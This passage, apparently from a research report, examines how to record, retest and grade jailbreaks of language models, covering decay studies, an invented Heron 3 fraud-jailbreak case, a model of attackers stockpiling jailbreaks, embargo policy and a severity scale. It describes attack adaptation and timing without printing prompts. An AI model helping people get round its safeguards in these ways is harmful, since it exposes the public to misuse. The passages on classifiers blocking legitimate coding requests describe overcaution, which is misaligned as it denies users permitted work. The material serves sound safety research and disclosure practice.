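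Resellers add another uncertainty, because the model they serve may not be the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, using prompts drawn partly from JailbreakBench. At one service, the answers from "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed statistically from the official ones. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, since the test covers only the prompts tried.

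All these methods need reference answers from the time of the attack, which nobody can collect afterwards. If a tester saves a few hundred harmless answers along with the jailbreak, later readers can check whether the system has changed.

### A frozen copy or the live service?

Researchers disagree about which system is worth testing. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues for open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can run exactly the same version years later. Studies of a closed model can't be repeated once the company retires it. On this view, a finding that nobody can repeat is weak science, even if it was alarming at the time.

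The argument against testing a frozen copy is that attackers use the current service, with its filters, system prompt and latest model, and a frozen copy can misrepresent it badly. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in Chinese models, found that the official web chatbots blocked many prompts that the same companies' downloadable models answered, so testing only the downloads would have made the products look much more permissive. Open weights also don't guarantee a fixed system when another company hosts them, as the 34 suspected changes suggest.

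Both arguments are sound, because testing a frozen copy can show whether the original claim was true, but only testing the live service can show whether the danger remains. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that studies of commercial models record the API version, access date and settings, and also include at least one open model. In a jailbreak report, the open model also serves as a control. If the attack fails on the live service but still works on the open model, the retester probably ran it correctly.

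Testing the old snapshot as well as the live service helps to explain the result:

| Old snapshot, original settings | Live service now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Still works | The weakness remains |
| Still works | Rarely works | The finding was right, and the newer model or its settings now resist the attack |
| Rarely works | Rarely works | The first result was luck or an error, or a filter in front of both has changed |
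| Rarely works | Still works | The report left out something that the live service adds, such as a system prompt |

### A complete record

The following report, the company Alder and its model Heron 3 are all invented. A tester has found a prompt that gets Heron 3 to help with financial fraud.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provider and route | Alder's own API, standard account, European region; not the chat app |
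| Model name sent | heron-3, an alias |
| Model ID returned | heron-3-2026-06-02 on every attempt |
| API and test software | API version 2026-08-01; test script 1.4 |
| System prompt, tools, memory | None; new conversation for each attempt |
| Sampling settings | Alder's fixed defaults; answers of up to 1,000 tokens |
| Seed and fingerprint | No seed available; fingerprint A71 throughout |
| Fallback model | Switched off |
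| Input | One fixed prompt for one harmful request |
| Time | September 7–9, 2026; exact time and request ID for each attempt |
| Attempts | 100, a number chosen in advance; two timeouts rerun and logged separately |
| Results | 60 harmful answers, 35 refusals by the model, 5 blocks by the classifier |
| Judge | Two people using a written rule; a third settled three disagreements |
| Reference answers | 25 harmless prompts and 25 permitted questions about fraud, ten answers each |
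| Control | The same prompt on a downloaded open-weight model, identified by its file hash: 44 of 100 |
| Private file | Prompt, outputs and logs, with a public hash |
| Disclosure | Report sent to Alder on September 10; 60-day embargo |

Alder strengthens its classifier on October 5. A week later, it starts its own series of 100 attempts, using the tester's script and judges. After 20 attempts it has six successes, compared with the tester's 12 at the same point. A manager at Alder wants to announce that the repair has halved the success rate.

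A fall from 12 successes in 20 attempts to 6 in 20 is not enough to conclude that the system changed. The shuffling test for log probabilities works here too. Randomly splitting the 40 results into two groups of 20 produces a difference of at least six successes about 11% of the time. With 100 attempts in each series, a fall from 60 successes to 30 is the same in percentage terms, but chance would almost never produce it.

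| Before | After | Plausible change in the success rate (95% interval) | Chance of a gap this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | From a 54-point fall to a 1-point rise | 11% |
| 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | A fall of 16 to 42 points | Less than 0.01% |

The other fields help to explain the fall in the success rate. The model ID hasn't changed, and the answers to the harmless prompts show no detectable difference. The model itself refused 37 times, compared with 35 before. But the classifier blocked 33 attempts, up from five, and it now also blocks more of the permitted questions about fraud. The prompt still works on the open model in 47 of 100 attempts, so a mistake in Alder's test is unlikely. The new classifier roughly halved the success rate, but it blocks some legitimate users and still lets the attack through 30% of the time, so the jailbreak isn't fixed.

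### How many clean attempts are enough?

On November 3, Alder points the name heron-3 at a new snapshot. The tester tries the prompt another 100 times and gets no harmful answers. Alder now wants to claim that the attack works less than 1% of the time.

The data don't support that yet. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, so it would still produce a clean result 37% of the time. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which *n* attempts would have only a 5% chance of all failing:

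$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 attempts the limit is 2.95%, so the attack could still work nearly 3% of the time. The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, reaches 3.7%. To bring the limit down to 1%, Alder needs 299 attempts without a success. If it expects one success, it should plan for about 475 attempts to support the same 1% limit.

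Testers should also spread the attempts over several days, because 300 requests in one hour might all reach the same servers in the same condition. A person has to read every flagged answer, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals would produce about three false successes in 300 attempts.

The tester runs 200 more attempts, again with no successes. Then the tester sends the prompt to the old snapshot, heron-3-2026-06-02, which customers can still request by its full name. It works in 31 of 100 attempts. The final entry in the record should therefore give two results: for this request, the prompt probably works less than 1% of the time on the new snapshot and still works about 30% of the time on the old one. Customers who chose the old snapshot for its stability will remain exposed until they switch or Alder retires it. Neither result covers reworded versions of the prompt, which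 nobody has tried.

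## How quickly do documented attacks stop working?

The prompt against the invented model Heron 3 lost half its success rate when Alder strengthened its classifier, then nearly all of it when Alder released a new snapshot. Both losses are decay, the loss of effectiveness of a documented attack over time or across versions. People use "the jailbreak is dead" for at least four different events:

| What happened | How to check | Result for Heron 3 |
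|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt fails on the same named model | Send it again under the same model ID | 60% fell to 30% |
| The exact prompt fails on a successor | Send it to the new version, and to the old one for comparison | 0 of 300 on the new snapshot, 31 of 100 on the old |
| The technique fails even after adaptation | Have someone spend a stated amount of effort adapting it | Nobody tried |
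| The prompt vanishes from circulation | Search the places where people share prompts | The tester never published it |

A jailbreak prompt may still work after it disappears from forums, or people may keep sharing it months after it stops working. A claim about how long jailbreaks last means little unless the writer says whether they ended when people stopped sharing them or when they stopped working.

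### Survival curves and censoring

Medical researchers use survival curves to show what share of patients are still alive at each point after a diagnosis. The same kind of curve could show what share of jailbreaks still work a given number of months after testers documented them. Both curves are harder to estimate because many records are censored, meaning they end before the patient dies or the jailbreak stops working.

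Suppose researchers document ten prompts on the same day and retest them every month. By month 2, two have stopped working. After the month 3 test, providers retire the models that four of the others were written for, so nobody can test those four again. By month 5, two of the remaining four have stopped. The last two still work when the study ends at month 6.

Six of the ten records are censored. Four of those prompts lasted at least three months and two lasted at least six, but nobody knows how much longer they would have worked. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which looks at each time *t_i* when something failed and counts only the prompts that the researchers could still test:

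$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *d_i* is the number of prompts that failed at that time and *n_i* is the number under test just before it. For month 5 this gives (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 2/4), or 40% of prompts still working. Counting the four lost prompts as failures would give 20%, and counting them as survivors would give 60%. Averaging the lifetimes of the four known failures gives 3.5 months, which is too short because it leaves out every prompt that lasted longer.

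The estimate assumes that the lost prompts would have failed at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful for jailbreaks, because providers tend to retire their oldest models first, and those may have the weakest defences. The curve also treats failure as complete and permanent. An attack whose success rate falls from 60% to 30% has only partly failed, so the researchers would need to set a threshold for failure. They would also have to keep testing failed prompts in case they work again on a later version.

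The published evidence is too sparse to plot a curve like this. Most studies compare only a few model versions or report a single retest, so they can show that an attack stopped working but seldom when it stopped.

### The same prompt on the same model

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of attack prompts and results for 100 harmful requests, provides one of the few before-and-after figures for a fixed set of prompts. The team sent two OpenAI models unchanged prompts that the automated attack GCG had produced on other models. The prompts succeeded on 47% of the requests for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4. After the team released the prompts, the success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches". The paper's latest version dates the evaluation to June 5, 2024.

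Only the GPT-3.5 rate could have fallen much, since GPT-4's was already at 4%. The team's software used dated snapshots of both models. If OpenAI kept the weights fixed, as the dated names imply, it probably changed a filter around the model.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the two numbers may come from different judges. An earlier version of the paper, which already included the note about 5%, gave 34% for GPT-3.5. That version used Llama Guard as the judge. The team switched to a better judge after finding in a later check that Llama Guard missed 61% of harmful answers. If the 5% came from Llama Guard, the fair comparison is 34% to 5%. The timing is also unclear, because the earlier version dates its tests to March 18 and neither version specifies whether its date refers to the first measurement or the retest. A patch may have caused the drop, but that is a guess. Chao and colleagues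 had shared the prompts privately with leading AI companies before publishing them, so either the private notice or the publication could have prompted a patch.

More frequent tests would settle questions like these. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024, but they left out jailbreaks because they lacked the time to run every attack weekly. The weekly tests measured misclassification, in which altered wording makes a model give the wrong label, such as calling a negative film review positive. GPT-3.5's results shifted sharply in mid-February, in the week when OpenAI pointed the alias gpt-3.5-turbo at a new snapshot, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Jailbreak success may also change abruptly when an alias is pointed at a new snapshot, but the weekly tests can't establish that.

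An exact prompt doesn't lose effectiveness on a downloaded open-weight model, because the file stays the same and whoever runs it decides whether to add a filter. Attacks on the same named model therefore stop working mostly on hosted services.

### The same prompt on a successor

The clearest evidence about successor models is also old. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similar prompts and chose five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 forbidden questions, asked each combination five times, and repeated the test on three snapshots of GPT-3.5. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller groups.

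| GPT-3.5 snapshot, 2023 | Questions with no jailbreak | 55 common prompts, average | Best of the 55 | 129 less common prompts, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The prompts were almost as effective in the second snapshot as in the first, but had lost most of their effect by the third. The decline varied by prompt, with 39 of the 55 common prompts falling below a 10% success rate while three of the less common ones still worked more than 80% of the time.

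Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard to GPT-3.5 that reacts to the jailbreak text itself, which fits all of the results. The model answered the plain questions, many of which only asked for things like legal or financial advice, as often as before, so OpenAI does not seem to have made it more cautious in general. On the November snapshot, adding a jailbreak made an answer much less likely. Shen and colleagues also found that the model refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts.

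A jailbreak prompt can also fail on a successor model when nobody has tried to block it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prompt's success varies by chance. They started with 75 small models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models in each set differed only in the random seed for pretraining (the main training run on text), which determined the starting weights and the order of the text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, and sent each of the 150 resulting models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, repeating each prompt 20 times.

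When two models shared a pretraining run, the attack template that worked best on one was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs, compared with only 27% when the models came from different runs. A tester who tries last year's best attack on a newly trained model could easily find that it is no longer the most effective, even though the developer has fixed nothing.

A prompt that is no longer the strongest on a new model may still work, however. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on another from a different pretraining run, where they worked only about 7% less often. GPT-3.5's fall from 67% to 10% is far larger, which strengthens the case that OpenAI did something deliberate. The comparison is rough, because the models in Chang's study had at most a billion parameters and the study counted any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal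 as a success. Successive commercial models also differ in much more than the random seed. Even so, a retest on a successor should cover a set of old prompts and not just the strongest one.

Sometimes an old prompt remains fully effective on a newer model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak. The team then used a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on all of the requests without any changes, and using it took about 15 minutes.

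The team ran the test through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter for a jailbreak that was already public. Apparently it had not, or the filter didn't work. This is only one jailbreak, and Struppek and colleagues don't report how many other old ones they tried, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of attacks still work after a new release.

### Why 0DIN's counts are not survival rates

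The bounty program 0DIN tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 entries worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The second count is 70% of the first, and the third is 12% of the second, but these percentages may not be the shares of jailbreaks that survived each change of model.

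The counts don't support either percentage, because Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the overlap between the three lists. If all 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 were among the 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, then 70% survived. But if 60 of the 91 were newer entries, or old ones that had failed on Opus 4.7, then only 31 of the 130 survived, or 24%.

The last count is also hard to interpret because it isn't clear how much of the catalogue 0DIN tested. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, citing a US government directive, and this cut 0DIN's testing short. Hall writes that 0DIN had done its run before then, but also that 11 is a minimum. If 0DIN tested only an eighth of the catalogue, 11 successes would be about what we would expect from a model as vulnerable as Opus 4.8.

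The way jailbreaks enter the catalogue may also exaggerate the trend. Any jailbreak that researchers first found on Opus 4.7 automatically counts against that model, while a later model has no such entries at release. Hall doesn't say how many entries this affects, or how many attempts each one got.

The trend may still be real. If 0DIN tested most of its catalogue, a fall from 91 to 11 would be hard to explain otherwise, and a later test also supports it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 resisted FAR.AI's attacks. But FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, and any of 0DIN's 11 could get an answer to a dangerous question without meeting that standard. To measure decay, 0DIN could publish a table with one row per jailbreak, showing when it entered the catalogue and how often it worked on each model.

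### Techniques that people adapt

An attacker whose prompt stops working will usually change it. Shen and colleagues used simple automatic methods to reword the 55 common prompts, then tested them on the November snapshot of GPT-3.5. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best method recovered about half of the drop since June. The highest rate for any prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

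Beating a prompt's original success rate took about seven to ten rewordings on average. A report that a technique "still works" after adaptation should therefore include how many versions the tester tried.

Researchers can also rerun the whole attack method on each model, generating new prompts each time. *JailMeter* (2026) did this with 11 published methods on four Llama and eight GPT models. The methods were generally less successful on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Larger models were sometimes easier to attack, because they were better at following complicated prompts.

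*JailMeter* counts an answer as a success only if it gives concrete, complete content that fits the original harmful request. Comparing the answer with the original request matters for methods that keep rewriting the request, since the final version may ask for something much less harmful.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues found a less regular pattern. They ran three automated methods (GPTfuzz, PAIR and TAP) against successive versions of three model families, with GPT-4 as the judge:

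| Models | Resistance to the three jailbreak methods |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Strongest in the November 2023 snapshot, weaker again in its January 2024 successor |
| GPT-4 | Strongest in the January 2024 version; the April 2024 version was the weakest against GPTfuzz |
| GPT-4o | Strongest in the latest version tested, from November 2024 |
| Llama, 7–8 billion parameters | Strongest in Llama 2; Llama 3 was the weakest against GPTfuzz and TAP |
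| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Stronger in newer versions |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | The newest version refused the most unoptimised requests but resisted the attacks less well than earlier ones |

Both this team and Shen's found that the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 was unusually hard to jailbreak, and the next version lost some of that protection. This suggests that a jailbreak a developer has blocked can start working again after an update. The experiment doesn't show whether any particular old prompt did, because the methods wrote new prompts for each model.

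The Llama results are harder to interpret. Some versions were base models, which are not trained to refuse requests, yet the judge recorded nearly all of them as rejecting almost every plain harmful request. They probably gave useless answers that the judge counted as rejections. If so, the later versions may look worse partly because they write more coherent text.

The two studies can both be right, because newer models can be harder to jailbreak on average even if some updates make a model easier to jailbreak. A developer deciding whether an old report still applies therefore has to test the new version rather than rely on the average.

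### Time online and time working

Shen and colleagues identified five jailbreak prompts that worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earliest of which had "persisted online for over 240 days". That figure is how long people kept sharing the prompt, though it is often cited as how long jailbreaks last. The team measured the prompt's success rate on model snapshots from March 2023, not on the model that was current on day 240.

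In the team's later test on the November snapshot, none of the 55 common prompts worked even half the time. People may keep posting a prompt long after it has stopped working on new models, because old posts stay up and are easy to copy.

Shen and colleagues found that one group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Members had explicitly asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. Anyone using Reddit posts to measure how long those prompts circulated would have missed the first months. The website JailbreakChat stopped adding prompts after May 2023, but we can't infer from this whether the ones it listed still worked.

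In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how the mix of jailbreaks changes. They trained a detector to recognise jailbreak prompts using the first month of their data, then did not update it for the rest of 2023. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained a detector every week on its own labels, with no further human labelling, it missed 0.3% overall, while a detector they never updated missed 4%.

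The rising miss rate shows that attacks were changing, but not whether old ones had stopped working, because the study didn't test old prompts on new chatbots. If anything, the result shows that a safeguard classifier gradually gets worse when its developer doesn't update it. An attack that the classifier used to catch could return in wording it doesn't recognise.

The 5.5% also depends on a simulation. The researchers had no access to real company traffic, so they generated about 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreaks by sampling from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat. For each day, they picked ten prompts at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing votes. They dated each prompt's first appearance to the day its votes peaked. Because most of the data comes from only 76 prompts, a few newly popular ones could account for much of the rise.

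Piet and colleagues call the drift slow. After nine months the old detector still caught more than 94% of the jailbreaks, so most of them must have resembled the early ones. However, the study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it. Real attackers would have more reason to change their prompts if a filter kept blocking them.

### When an attacker would rather wait

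All of this evidence concerns attacks that somebody chose to reveal. An attacker with a strong jailbreak might prefer to keep it secret until a more capable model comes out. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of that choice.

The model makes two assumptions about an attacker who waits Δ months. The probability that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, so *h* is its half-life. The value of a working jailbreak rises in a straight line, gaining one unit every τ months, where τ is the time it takes AI capabilities to double. If using the jailbreak today is worth $100, using it after one doubling is worth $200, and after two it is worth $300. The expected value of waiting is the probability multiplied by the value:

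$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

To find the best delay, differentiate with respect to Δ:

$$U'(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left[\frac{1}{\tau}-\frac{\ln 2}{h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

Inside the brackets, 1/τ is the gain from waiting for a better model, and the other term is the expected loss from the jailbreak failing in the meantime. The attacker should wait until the two are equal, which happens when 1 + Δ/τ = *h*/(τ ln 2). Since nobody can wait a negative amount of time, the best delay is

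$$\Delta^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, based on METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Waiting is then worthwhile if *h* is more than 4.3 × ln 2, or about three months.

| Half-life (*h*) | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | – | 1 |
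| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |

The weak point is *h*, which the essay assumes and does not measure. Evidence on public jailbreaks can't supply it, because developers can read those jailbreaks and train filters on them. A secret jailbreak fails only if somebody else finds it, or if a general improvement or a new model happens to stop it. Secret jailbreaks should therefore last longer, but studies of prompts on Reddit can't show how much longer. The essay cites an estimate that secretly held software exploits survive for a median of about five years, but it has no equivalent figure for jailbreaks.

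A constant half-life also describes the existing data poorly. The average success rates on GPT-3.5 would give a half-life of more than nine years over the 104 days between the first two snapshots, but only 54 days over the next 146 days. This is only an illustration, because success rates are not survival probabilities, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether the developer acted during the period.

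The three-month threshold also depends on the straight-line assumption. If the value of a jailbreak doubled with each doubling of capabilities, the attacker would gain by waiting whenever *h* was longer than 4.3 months, and would then do best to wait forever. Real attackers can't wait forever because they need money or results. They can also use a jailbreak sparingly now while saving it for later, an option the model doesn't include.

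Still, the model implies that if some capable attackers are withholding their best attacks, testers and bounty programs don't see the strongest ones, and a falling count of working public jailbreaks makes a system look safer than it is. This is plausible for well-funded groups, which already stockpile software exploits, but the essay contains no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks.

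### What this means for embargoes

No study gives a half-life for jailbreaks that could be used to calculate the right embargo length. The evidence suggests that a jailbreak may still work when an embargo ends. The common GPT-3.5 prompts were nearly as effective on a snapshot from three and a half months later, and the public DeepSeek jailbreak still worked after the release of a new model. When attacks suddenly stopped working, researchers suspected that the developer had blocked them.

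For a hosted model, it is therefore reasonable to give the developer around 60 days by default to act, but the full prompt shouldn't become public just because that time has passed. Before releasing the prompt, the tester should try it and some reworded versions on every model version that customers can still use. If they still work when the time is up, the tester can publish the summary and keep the prompt private.

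Keeping even the summary secret until the jailbreak stops working would be a mistake, because a developer could then delay publication indefinitely by doing nothing, and other people may already have found the same technique. Telling other affected developers during the embargo gives them a chance to block an attack that somebody may be saving to use on those developers' next models.

Open-weight models need a different approach, because delaying a report doesn't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. An embargo can give hosting companies time to add filters and the developer time to improve its next release, but after that a longer delay achieves little. FAR.AI reports patchable flaws to developers and shares unpatchable ones with the wider community, so that companies building on the model know about the risk.

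The tester and the developer should both keep the prompt after the embargo ends. GPT-3.5 became easier to jailbreak again one version after its most resistant snapshot, and a developer can catch such a reversal only by running old attacks against each new release.

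## Can severity be graded so that different parties agree?

How long an embargo should last and how quickly a jailbreak should be fixed depend on how much harm it could do. People who agree on what a transcript says can still disagree about the potential harm. In June 2026, a leading model went offline worldwide for 19 days because of such a disagreement.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

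On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), while Amazon's side comes mainly from press reports. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the finding with US officials. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, which relays other outlets' reporting, dates Jassy's warning to June 11. It adds that the government had asked Amazon for feedback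 on the model, so it isn't clear whether Amazon or the government initiated contact.

The government publicly cited national security. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a later letter to Anthropic in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed "significant progress" in the negotiations and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. In the letter as reported, Lutnick doesn't explain how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

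The parties even disagree about which jailbreak set off the ban. Anthropic's timeline names the Amazon report, while 0DIN has named a different one. Other jailbreak claims were circulating at the time, and Anthropic disputed one made publicly by Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Press accounts of the directive mostly support Anthropic's version. A public identifier like a CVE number would at least have made clear which finding everyone was discussing.

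### Repeating the result on weaker models

Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had done what Amazon described, but argued in its defence that other models could do the same. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all of which it considers less capable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

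This was the right kind of experiment for judging severity, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, reached a similar conclusion. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

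The experiment doesn't show how reliably each model finds the vulnerabilities, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts each one needed. A model that finds a vulnerability once in 50 attempts "could" identify it, but an attacker would much rather have one that finds it every time. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. To learn whether the technique could do more, a tester would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to that class, but it doesn't describe such a test.

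Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this range of requests the safety margin. The company considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests within the margin, more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and most serious if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. It judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor.

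That description fits the list of vulnerabilities better than the exploit. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find in its "low-risk dual use" category. It puts exploit development in the high-risk category and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A short demonstration is far from a working attack, and if every other model can write it, the practical danger is small. Still, an official who saw a model produce exploit code it was supposed to withhold had some reason to think a safeguard had failed.

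Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more ordinary coding and debugging requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% is based on, and the figure doesn't cover reworded versions of the technique. According to Anthropic, the rare answers that get past the classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

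Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, which developed the safeguards, the researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong" in general. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't make that claim in its post. If CAISI also thought highly of the old safeguards before the ban, officials disagreed among themselves about the risk, but Anthropic doesn't say when the researchers formed their view.

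### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute left both sides without an agreed way to rate the finding's severity. Developers can't avoid rating severity by removing every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If some jailbreak always exists, its existence can't determine whether a model is fit for release, so developers and governments have to judge how serious it is.

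Anthropic's answer is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it published as an early draft in July 2026 while working on it with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it has no level for instructions for a chemical weapon. A grader scores four axes:

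| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the same technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or attack types |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
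| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can be raised but never lowered.

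Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity rating. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need its own response, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. There may be no quick way to block the jailbreak. Or it may combine with other unfixed problems to create a greater risk.

The rule against lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to downgrade a bad result at the end, but the developer can still give low scores on the four axes, which require most of the judgement. The draft is also unclear on whether a grader can raise a finding that the zero rule has already stopped. This matters for the Amazon report because, if Anthropic's tests on other models are right, its capability gain was zero or close to it. Under a strict reading, the zero rule would then stop the finding and a grader couldn't raise it.

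### How retries affect a CJS level

Repeatability affects the severity score mainly through ease of weaponization, where Anthropic gives a low score to a jailbreak that needs many retries. But this axis is supposed to measure human effort, and retrying takes little effort once someone has written a script. A prompt that works 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average. Two graders could both follow the draft and still disagree about that prompt, because one might count 100 retries as a serious obstacle while the other might count a single command that runs overnight.

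Unreliable answers can also reasonably lower the score for capability gain. If a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, the attacker still has to supply the expertise. But refusals and wrong answers are different problems, because an attacker can see a refusal immediately and try again but may waste days on a plausible wrong answer. A grader who treats both as "unreliable" could mark the jailbreak down twice for the same failure.

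For the worst outputs, Anthropic agrees with those who count any success. It lets a grader raise the level for a newly discovered critical vulnerability even if the technique that found it is "narrow or unreliable". One success is enough because the attacker can keep using the vulnerability without running the jailbreak again.

Anthropic could remove much of the ambiguity by asking for the number of attempts and successes, and by scoring ease at a stated number of attempts, neither of which is in the draft.

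### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers already have, so the same jailbreak can get different scores at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with hypothetical examples in which someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a real and very serious vulnerability in the widely used logging software Log4j. In one example, this happens in December 2021, when the vulnerability became public, and in another it happens today.

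| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| What else can find it | Nothing, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| Result | Scored on all four axes, and more severe | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both columns. A later reader who sees only "CJS-0" might conclude that the technique was always harmless, and one who sees only the 2021 level might rush to fix something that no longer matters. The score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison. For the Amazon finding, a useful entry would give the date of the tests, the eight models Anthropic tried, and the number of attempts for each.

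A fall in the number of severe jailbreaks would also be poor evidence that models are getting safer. As publicly available tools improve, more findings drop to zero severity, even if developers haven't changed their safeguards.

Choosing the baseline is harder when the other tools are AI models with their own safeguards. A rival model may find the same vulnerability, but only after someone jailbreaks it too. If the grader counts that model as an existing tool, a developer can point to its least secure competitor and score its own jailbreak at zero. This is a practical problem, because FAR.AI's researchers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If the grader doesn't count the rival model, the scale leaves out help that attackers can easily get. The draft's phrase "comparable publicly deployed resources" allows either reading. Anthropic doesn't say whether the models in its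 own comparison needed jailbreaking.

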